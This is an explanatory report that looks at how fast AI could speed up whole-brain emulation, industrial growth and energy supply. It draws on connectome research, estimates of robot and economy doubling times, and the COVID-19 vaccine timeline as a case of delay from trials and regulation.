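A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not what happens when one of them sends a signal. Electron microscope images reveal little about the receptors that detect signals at a synapse or the ion channels that determine when a neuron fires. They also leave out most neuromodulators, chemicals that spread between cells and change how neurons respond for seconds or hours. Many maps also poorly record gap junctions, the connections through which electricity passes directly between cells.

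Synapses change with experience, so an emulation also needs both the strength of each synapse at the moment of preservation and the rules by which it would have changed afterwards. An emulation with the right strengths but no learning rules might remember its childhood but be unable to form new memories.

The worm shows how much these details matter. In 2023, researchers used light to activate neurons in its head one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses, including more than 300 neuropeptides. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two genetically identical worms of the same age, and it is not clear which of these differences affect behaviour.

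Researchers most often measure neurons' activity with calcium imaging, in which an added protein glows when a neuron is active. They can record about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain this way, but only about once a second, far too slowly to catch individual signals. In a mouse they can record about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so even the best microscopes can image only 1 to 1.3 millimetres deep. In people, surgeons have recorded about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

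Mammal brain tissue is opaque, which makes it hard to measure how neurons behave, and more intelligence would not change that. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning to predict neurons' behavior from their structure and molecules in small animals, where researchers can measure all three, and then applying the predictions to mammals. AI should be good at finding such patterns once the data exist. The plan could fail if the patterns don't carry over to mammals. Many worm neurons, for example, use gradual changes in voltage, while mammal brains rely mostly on sharp pulses called spikes.

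### Simulated worms and flies

Biologists have had a worm connectome since 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started around 2011, built a simulated worm, with a body and nervous system, that can crawl. BAAIWorm (2024) includes 136 of the roughly 300 neurons, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and controls a body with 96 muscles. It moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. But its developers had electrical measurements for only five representative neurons. They used an optimisation program to find synaptic properties that reproduced recorded activity, and other properties might have reproduced it equally well.

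Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the connectome. The best network could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how errors fell with more data, the researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. If each recording lasted 16 minutes, as in one recent study, one microscope could collect them all in about 93 days, and a hundred microscopes could do it in about a day. Much of the delay with the worm therefore seems to come from a lack of coordinated work, which AI and laboratory robots could overcome quickly.

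The most impressive whole-brain model so far is of the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, using the connectome of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron has a voltage V, which changes according to

τ × dV/dt = V_rest − V + input

where V_rest is its resting voltage and τ determines how quickly it returns there. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The effect of one neuron on another is

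effect = W × (number of synapses) × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

The researchers adjusted only one number, W, which is the same for every synapse in the brain. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The model's predictions matched experiments in 91% of 164 cases, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. This is strong evidence that wiring alone explains a lot about these circuits. However, the model has no activity until it is stimulated, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. The model also lacks gap junctions, treats neuromodulators such as dopamine as ordinary excitatory signals, and cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, list most of these gaps in their report and say that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly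 brain with realistic activity at rest.

Pospisil and colleagues point out that the connectome doesn't show how strongly neurons affect each other in a living fly. They propose measuring this directly by stimulating neurons and recording the effects. A fly has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse, leaving around two million to test. That would take many experiments, but they could run in parallel on many flies.

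Lifelike movement alone doesn't show that a simulated animal's brain has been emulated. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly body that walks, flies and makes rapid turns. They controlled it with an artificial neural network trained to imitate recordings of real flies, without any model of a fly's brain. If someone connects a connectome to a similar body and the fly walks, they still have to show that the connectome is producing the steps, rather than a separately trained leg controller.

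### Running a human-sized model

The computing power needed depends on how much detail matters. For fairly simple models of mouse neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a real-time emulation would require between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. About 4,500 to 9,000 AI chips with 288 gigabytes each would provide that much memory. AI companies already operate much larger clusters, but moving data between the chips fast enough would be difficult because neurons in distant parts of the brain constantly exchange signals.

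A more detailed emulation would need far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10^18 operations per second with simple spiking neurons, 10^22 if the model included the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and 10^25 if it also included the chemistry inside them. If the chemistry proved necessary, researchers would have to wait for much better computers even after someone had scanned a brain successfully.

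Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They took the approximate density of connections between regions from medical scans and filled in the individual connections statistically, so the model doesn't represent anyone's actual wiring. The simulation achieved its main purpose, which was to show that computers can handle a network of this size.

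### Checking the emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues follow the 2008 roadmap in distinguishing an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

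A good test therefore has to use data that were not used to build the model. Researchers can hold back some recordings and see whether the model predicts them, or silence a neuron in both the animal and the model and compare what happens. Silencing neurons is the more demanding test, because many different combinations of synaptic strengths and ion channels can produce the same ordinary activity. The field has no agreed standard for passing. One of the first public benchmarks measures how well models predict activity in about 70,000 neurons of a zebrafish larva, and existing models do best over short periods.

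Memory offers a clearer test. Researchers could teach a worm or a mouse something, preserve and scan the animal, and test whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. The same approach would work for a person who had recorded some private memories beforehand, though a few correct answers would not rule out subtle changes in personality or judgement.

Some of these checks take calendar time. To test whether an emulation can learn a skill over a week, researchers have to simulate a week of its experience. At the speed of Lu and colleagues' simulation, this would take between 15 months and more than two years. At 100 times real time, it would take less than two hours. Faster hardware would not shorten the week that a living mouse needs to learn the same skill for comparison.

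### Davidad's proposal for human emulation before 2040

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, presented a plan in 2023 that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. He hoped that emulated researchers, running faster than living ones, could help make advanced AI safe. He discussed the plan with Sandberg, the neurotechnology researcher Lisa Thiergart and others in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), published on the forum LessWrong.

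He would start with organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. These can be thin enough for a microscope to record every neuron while the tissue is alive. Researchers would then preserve and scan the same organoid, and train AI to predict the recorded activity from the scan. Once the predictions were good enough, they would scan a whole human brain and use the same AI to turn the scan into a working model.

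Davidad argues that the scan must include certain proteins in cell membranes. People can react within a fraction of a second, too fast for chemicals to spread far through the brain, so the signals involved in quick thinking must be electrical, apart from the chemicals that cross the tiny gaps at synapses. Voltage differences exist only across cell membranes, and proteins in those membranes control them. He thinks at least dozens of types of these proteins matter, and that a scan would have to measure the amount of each throughout every neuron.

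Expansion microscopy could label the proteins with glowing tags, and davidad estimated what this would cost:

1. A brain and spinal cord of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded 11-fold in each direction, occupies about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope images about 10^-14 cubic metres per second, so the scan takes 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds.
3. Ten years is about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so the project needs around 600,000 microscopes.
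4. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion, not including research or operating costs.

Finishing in one year instead of ten would take six million microscopes, which would cost $1.2 trillion at the same price per microscope. X-rays would be much cheaper. He estimated that 300 synchrotron beams, at $10 million each, could do the work in ten years for $3 billion if they became about ten times as fast. But X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of tag. They would be enough only if the shape and size of a synapse revealed which proteins it contained, and researchers would first need to use expansion microscopy on samples from across the brain to find out whether this is true.

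Davidad put the chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's main cells besides neurons, would be one at about 30%. Another participant was more worried about the research process. If a simulation disagreed with the living tissue, the fault might lie in the software, the scan, the original recording or some part of biology that nobody had thought to measure. A team could spend years adjusting the model until it fitted the data without finding the missing part. AI could check the software, scan and recording quickly and all at once, but finding the missing biology would need new experiments.

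Sandberg suggested testing part of the process entirely on a computer. Researchers would take an artificial neural network whose workings they know, convert it into realistic three-dimensional virtual brain tissue, simulate a scan of it, and see whether their software could recover the original network. AI could run such tests as fast as its chips allowed. The tests would reveal mistakes in the analysis, but not biological processes missing from the virtual tissue.

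The most serious objection to the plan in the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is that the emulation might not be able to learn. Quick reactions may depend only on electrical signals, but solving a hard problem can take weeks, during which the brain changes. One commenter points out that some learning in worms takes several hours and happens through protein changes inside individual neurons, which a scan of membranes and synapses could miss. Davidad agreed that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Such an emulation might still answer questions using what the person already knew, but it would not meet the definition of whole-brain emulation, because the original brain could learn. Davidad has since stopped working on the idea.

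Davidad also ranked the tasks by how soon AI could speed them up. He put image analysis first, which AI had been accelerating since about 2017, followed by modelling how neurons behave, then directing microscopes to collect more information from each scan, and then designing the microscopes themselves. He thought manufacturing and maintaining a huge number of microscopes would be the hardest to automate. The participants said the main limits on speed also included running experiments and working out what is missing from a model.

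The same commenter would finish emulating the worm before moving on to larger brains. This would add little time. At one cubic millimetre per machine-year, imaging a whole worm takes about 18 hours and a fly's brain about two weeks, so an AI-run laboratory could complete many rounds of recording, scanning and modelling in a year. Mice would be much slower, since completing each scan in six months would take 900 microscopes. If the small animals took a year, mice took three six-month rounds, and a human scan took another year, the sequence would last three and a half years, even if the human emulation worked at the first attempt. The number of rounds is invented and is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has yet emulated even a worm and found out which details an emulation can leave out.

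## How fast equipment, factories and energy supply could grow

Most inventions depend on equipment that has to be manufactured first. For brain emulation, scanning even a mouse's brain quickly would take hundreds of microscopes. Researchers need instruments to run experiments, pilot plants to test whether a process works outside the laboratory, and computers to run simulations and the AI itself. The factories that make these things need machine tools, metals and electricity. Even if AI could finish a design in hours, the equipment to test it could take years to produce.

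### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American project to build an atomic bomb, had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80% went to two production sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs.

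Production also took up much of the time needed to develop the atomic bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was possible. By early May 1945 the uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium, and Oak Ridge did not supply enough to complete it until late July.

Even some of the physics depended on first building a plant. Los Alamos originally planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another, as in the uranium bomb. In 1944 Emilio Segrè tested the first plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and found that too many of its atoms split spontaneously, so the bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had warned that this might happen. But the tiny earlier samples came from particle accelerators and contained hardly any of the isotope responsible,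 so nobody could measure the problem until the reactor was running. The laboratory then had to develop a much harder design.

Better engineers could have avoided some of the construction. The Manhattan Project built plants for three methods of separating uranium because nobody knew which would work. It gave up on a fourth, the gas centrifuge, which turned out to need about a fiftieth as much electricity as the method used in the largest Oak Ridge plant. If someone had made centrifuges run reliably in 1943, the project could have used a far smaller power supply, but factories would still have had to make thousands of centrifuges.

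### Three stages of an industrial explosion

How long equipment would delay an invention depends partly on how fast production can grow. In an industrial explosion, physical production grows rapidly because robots and factories build more robots and factories. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that this would begin after AI abilities have started to grow explosively, and would at first be slower than that growth. A company that has trained a powerful AI can immediately run millions of copies, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. They add that some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers would lack the equipment for experiments. They describe three stages of the explosion.

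In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, for example by watching through cameras and advising each worker. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output and that better organisation could triple each firm's output. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. Together, these changes would multiply total output by 12, which they round to 10. The summary posted with *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could happen within a few years.

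The multiplication counts some gains twice if the best firms do well partly because they employ the best workers. The threefold gain from better organisation also looks high compared with the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. A factory better than 90% of its rivals gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one, and Binder thinks AI could remove only about a third of the differences between plants. The two estimates may measure different things, since a firm can produce more per worker by owning more machines. A tenfold increase in output would also take far more steel, glass and electricity, which better advice to workers would not supply by itself.

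### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could double in about one year with present machines and plenty of AI to control them.

One estimate compares what American manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. If a factory worth $1 billion produced $1 billion worth of new factories a year, the number of factories would double in a year. The note, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives the sector's 2022 output as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion, but these figures should be in trillions. The bureau's accounts put the whole economy's output that year at about $26 trillion, and manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of it. Its data, as used in *The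 AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026), put all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years in either unit. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less by assuming that AI would make the factories two to four times as productive.

The other estimate starts with a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. However, that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to recover it over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots in one year would require factories that paid for themselves in one year, which makes this part of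 the cost ten times as high. Building the factories in weeks would cost even more. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

Both methods give estimates of roughly two years before adjusting for cheaper or better thinking, so the one-year figure depends heavily on that adjustment. An appendix to the note even concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all at times doubled in number about every two years, but their makers could draw on a much larger economy for materials, machines and workers. Robot makers could do this only while robots were a small part of the economy.

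### Faster doubling and the comparison with animals

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Based on the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before growth becomes twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and the improvement comes in steps, the time needed to reach very fast growth is as follows:

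| Doublings before growth becomes twice as fast | Time until a doubling takes less than a week | Increase in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 64 times |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 9.8 years | 1.1 billion times |

The middle row matches the average for the whole economy. It assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate while the number of robots grows 260,000-fold, which is a very long extrapolation. Davidson and Hadshar extend the trend further, to 100 trillion humanoid robots, enough to use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At that point, the doubling time is a few hours under their middle assumption and less than a second under their most optimistic one. No factory could build anything in that time, so the trend would have to break down earlier. They also warn that any essential type of machinery that improved more slowly could hold back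 all the rest.

The third stage is nanotechnology, for which Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, based on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains because bacteria, which can double within hours, may be too simple to build complex machines. They concede that flies may also be too weak and unintelligent to rebuild an economy, and offer rats as the more cautious comparison.

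Flies show that physics allows something with a brain to copy itself in days, but a self-copying industry would have a much harder task. A fly larva eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start with ore, air and sunlight. Flies also only have to make more flies, whereas the industry would have to make mines, furnaces, power lines and computers, and its slowest essential part would limit the whole. We therefore can't estimate how long the industry would take to copy itself from how quickly flies do.

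The third stage's growth rate cannot help forecast the invention of nanotechnology, because that stage begins only once nanotechnology exists. Until then, equipment would come from workers directed by AI and from robot factories.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Comparing manufacturers' output with their own capital leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply them, but Binder's series includes these industries. His work is not entirely independent of Forethought's, since Davidson and Hadshar credit him with helping to suggest their factory-output method, and Davidson commented on his drafts.

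Binder starts with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. He adds official data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He then assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

For a single industry, this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy and 10 cents of replacement equipment, and that producing it requires factories worth 80 cents. The remaining 40 cents can pay for more factories, so

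growth rate = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5 per year

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.4 years. For many industries at once, the equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the materials and services they use up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, B the capital they need, and λ the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

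Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body can do the work of about four full-time workers, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking for more than a hundred workers. The second assumption depends on the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. But even if robots and computing are both ten times as expensive as he assumes, the economy in his model doubles in just over two years at present working hours.

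After allowing for poorer ore and construction delays, Binder's main result is a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, Binder writes that at today's costs, an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one year to double.

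Construction delays matter more when growth is faster. Binder illustrates this with an economy in which capital produces new capital at a rate a, and each new piece takes a time τ to come into use. The growth rate λ is then the solution of

λ = a × e^(−λτ)

The table gives the doubling times for a delay of six months.

| New capital produced per year, per unit of existing capital | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
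|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 days | 360 days |
| 10 | 25 days | 95 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 44 days |

Because factories take time to build, making the machines a hundred times as productive shortens the doubling time only about eightfold, just as faster thinking gives limited help to research that includes long experiments. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The average delay before materials and equipment become productive is about half the building time, because builders install some of them near the end.

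### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings. The American economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would have to change first. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) works out the fastest way to make this change without lowering living standards.

Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because these industries are now small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy production takes about four to five years to double under Binder's most plausible assumptions, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the change, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings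 and machines for reuse would save a few months at most. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder measures time from the point when machines can replace every worker. If top-expert AI arrived before robots with skilful enough hands, the time needed to develop and build those robots would have to be added. He expects this gap to be short because an AI that can do every remote job should also be able to control a machine, and people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s. The arms work well under human control, which supports his view that control is the harder problem, but remote operators have mostly done specialised tasks and have not had to run a whole factory.

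The speed of a single project can depend more on the growth of a few specialised suppliers than on the growth of the whole economy. For example, davidad estimated that 600,000 brain-scanning microscopes would cost $120 billion, which is only about 0.4% of America's yearly output. A government or large company could take the metal and electricity for them from other uses without waiting for the economy to double. The lenses, lasers and detectors would be harder to get, because their makers now supply a much smaller market and would have to expand first.

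In Part 3, Binder estimates that redesigning production for an economy with cheap robots would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology. Firms would no longer need offices, canteens or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine's output in its thirtieth year hardly matters. Some older methods would become attractive again. For example, a steel mill from 1947 used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots could supply the labour. Binder calls these changes a "grab bag" of effects and is most confident about removing the things that only human workers need.

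### The energy limit

Energy sets a separate limit on growth. An energy system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If building a solar panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that depends on such panels cannot grow faster than 10% a day, however cheap everything else becomes.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films with two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. They weigh about 100 grams per square metre and are stapled to the ground. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, supply power at night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. The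 whole system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it.

This figure leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. To include it, Binder calculates how long each plant must run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy that went into the plant itself. For an aluminium smelting cell this takes about 15.5 days. Aluminium smelting accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days, so the cell contributes 2.97 × 15.5, or about 46 days squared. The contributions from all the steps add up to C = 154 days squared. Faster growth gives each factory less time to earn back its energy before the next one is needed, so the payback time rises with the growth rate λ:

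payback time = T + λC, where T = 10.4 days

Growth reaches its limit when λ equals one divided by the payback time, which gives

λ(T + λC) = 1

or 154λ² + 10.4λ − 1 = 0. The positive solution is

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

At that rate, energy supply would double in 0.693 / 0.054, or about 13 days. If the factories took no energy to build, it would double in about a week. Delays in construction and materials supply raise the doubling time from 13 days to 16. With factories like today's, the same solar power system could double in about 32 days, not counting delays.

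The numbers depend on parts that nobody has made on this scale. Perovskite panels of this type are not in large-scale production. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances, which AI would have to complete before the doubling could begin. But many components contribute to the total energy, so an error in one would not change the total much.

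The result is also only an upper limit for the whole economy. If energy were free but other technologies stayed as they are today, the maximum growth rate in the input-output calculation would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from roughly seven months to five and a half. Steel and machine tool production would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with much faster growth. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and limits that are harder to calculate from physics.

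### Raw materials

Building the solar power system at a scale of 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, would take more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, but they would probably have to find a design without caesium. Copper would run short only after a much larger expansion.

Among the metals used across the economy, copper is the one whose ore is getting noticeably worse. The average ore has gone from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now. Binder estimates in Part 1 that miners supplying an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper and need 3.3 times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. In ore below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and separating them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

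Industry can often replace a scarce metal with another. Aluminium is very common in the Earth's crust, and an aluminium wire needs only about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current. When copper was scarce in the Second World War, the Manhattan Project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make magnet coils. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, because mining is such a small part of the economy. Oil is a greater problem, since quadrupling the economy by present methods would use up most of what remains. These shortages are unlikely to stop a laboratory from making a prototype, which needs special materials more than large amounts of common ones.

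### Energy for nanotechnology

Binder leaves atomically precise manufacturing out of his energy calculation. He points out, however, that nanotechnology's batteries could hold only as much energy as chemical bonds allow, and its cables would still lose power over long distances. If it relied on energy stored overnight and sent across a country, it would still take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if the machines used energy where they collected it.

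This is much slower than the 17 minutes in which a billion-atom device might copy itself if it placed a million atoms a second. Suppose that making a kilogram of such devices takes 100 megajoules, somewhat more than making a kilogram of aluminium. Doubling a kilogram of them in 17 minutes would then take about 100 kilowatts, which an ordinary industrial power supply could provide. After 17 doublings, which would take less than five hours, the devices would weigh 131 tonnes, and doubling them again in 17 minutes would take 13 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large nuclear reactors.

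At that point the devices would have to build their own power supply. Binder's solar film delivers an average of about 40 watts per square metre, so each kilogram of devices would need 2,500 square metres of film, weighing 250 kilograms. Making the film would take most of the energy and determine the rate of growth. Energy would therefore hardly delay a first self-copying machine or the first few tonnes of products, but it would limit how quickly nanotechnology could replace existing industry.

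### Chips

One commenter on Part 1 thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year with current technology might be the main difficulty. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could compensate for long delivery times by starting more production earlier. The commenter doubted that spending alone could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. Binder acknowledged that his tables might hide the problem because they combine chips with other products.

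The history of recent chip factories supports the commenter's worry about time. The Taiwanese company TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. After a chip factory is built, engineers still have to adjust hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips work. Binder counts this among the delays that robots working around the clock could not eliminate. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it makes a few dozen a year. ASML depends on specialised suppliers for mirrors and lasers.

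Another commenter pointed out that this bottleneck may apply only to the most advanced chips. Robots, microscopes and power equipment can mostly use simpler ones, which many more factories can make. AI benefits most from the advanced chips. If these were scarce, the owners of AI would have to choose between running more AI researchers and running simulations for those researchers.

### Waiting times in 2026

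Advanced AI would start from an economy in which new power plants already take years to connect and build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to the start of operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. That time includes technical studies, permits, disputes over who should pay for new lines, and construction.

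Buyers also wait several years for gas turbines and large transformers. Binder leaves these backlogs out of Part 3 because they reflect the number of orders ahead of a buyer, not the time it takes to build a turbine. This is reasonable for a mature robot economy that can expand its turbine factories. But in the first years after advanced AI, a new project would have to wait, buy someone else's place in the queue, or use another source of power. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction at first.

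Memory chips are a small example of what a sudden rise in demand can do. From late 2025, orders for AI data centres took so much of the supply that prices of some standard chips rose severalfold within months, and the shortage continued into 2026. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* called memory a good indicator of what a "speed crunch" looks like. Manufacturers could respond quickly only by switching existing production lines from one type of memory to another, since new factories take years. An important research project could outbid other buyers for what it needed, but outbidding would help each AI company less as more of them tried to expand at once.

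### Whether the growth would happen

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair because input-output tables describe what industries can produce, not what owners, voters or governments will choose to do with that capacity. Binder agrees that growth could be slow if full automation never happens, but he regards the idea that it never will as a claim about technology, which can't be tested with the tables.

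Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth partly because, in their model, people keep performing some essential tasks for a long time, which limits production. Binder replies that workers freed from automated jobs could move to the remaining ones. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks too. This argument holds if most people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to do them. It is weaker for a task that few people can do, such as repairing a lithography machine, because the shortage would begin almost at once.

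Growth this fast would also depend on people wanting it. Another commenter on Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day if people remained in control of the economy. Others answered that rival countries could spend almost without limit on an arms race, and that some people might want to rebuild the world to suit their beliefs. Binder thinks competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce. He calculates that a fully automated economy would double every 20 months even if they reinvested only half, so ordinary consumption would slow the supply of new equipment much less than a decision not to build the robots would.

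## Regulation, consent and deliberate restraint

Even a project with a finished design and all its equipment may have to wait for permission. Some rules apply to a type of project whatever its purpose. For example, a laboratory needs a building permit and a power connection, and a new medicine needs trials. Other rules, such as the European Union's reporting requirements for very small particles, apply to a single technology. A government, company or profession may also decide to hold a technology back because its members think it dangerous or wrong.

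| Cause of delay | First working prototype | Reliable production | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for any project | Permits for the laboratory, ethical review of work on people and animals | Permits for factories and power supply | Safety approval of each product |
| Rules for one technology | Consent to a scan that destroys the brain | Limits on machines that copy themselves | Legal status of emulated people |
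| Decisions to hold back | Pauses or bans on research | Controls on equipment and exports | Bans on sale or use |

The table has no column for a sound design because hardly any rule stops someone from designing a machine on a computer. Most existing rules exempt small-scale research or treat it lightly, so they would delay use far more than they would delay a first prototype. Medicine is different, because nobody knows whether a new drug works until people have taken it.

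### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 or 11 January 2020, depending on the time zone. Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The company delivered the first batch 42 days after the sequence came out, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* gives 27 July as the start of the large trials that tested whether the vaccines prevented illness. Moderna applied for emergency authorisation on 30 November, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it on 18 December.

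| Step | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence to finished design | 2 | 0.6% |
| Design to first volunteer | 63 | 18% |
| First volunteer to start of the large trial | 133 | 39% |
| Start of the large trial to application | 126 | 37% |
| Application to authorisation | 18 | 5% |
| Total | 342 | 100% |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The design took only two days partly because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew how to keep the virus's spike protein in the right shape. AI could also have shortened that earlier work, which the table doesn't include.

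Biology accounts for much of the large trial. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, because the immune system has to respond to the first before the second can strengthen the response. Researchers then counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second dose. They also had to wait for people to catch the virus in everyday life. Among about 30,000 volunteers, split equally between vaccine and placebo, 185 people in the placebo group eventually fell ill and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented

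1 − 11/185 = 94% of cases

Doubling the number of volunteers would have roughly halved the wait for infections, but it would not have shortened the six weeks before the count began. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have been even quicker, but in 2020 doctors had few effective treatments for anyone who became seriously ill. British researchers did deliberately infect a few dozen young adults in 2021.

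In October 2020, the FDA added a requirement that half the volunteers have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). The agency also wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group (KUNC, *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance*, 2020).

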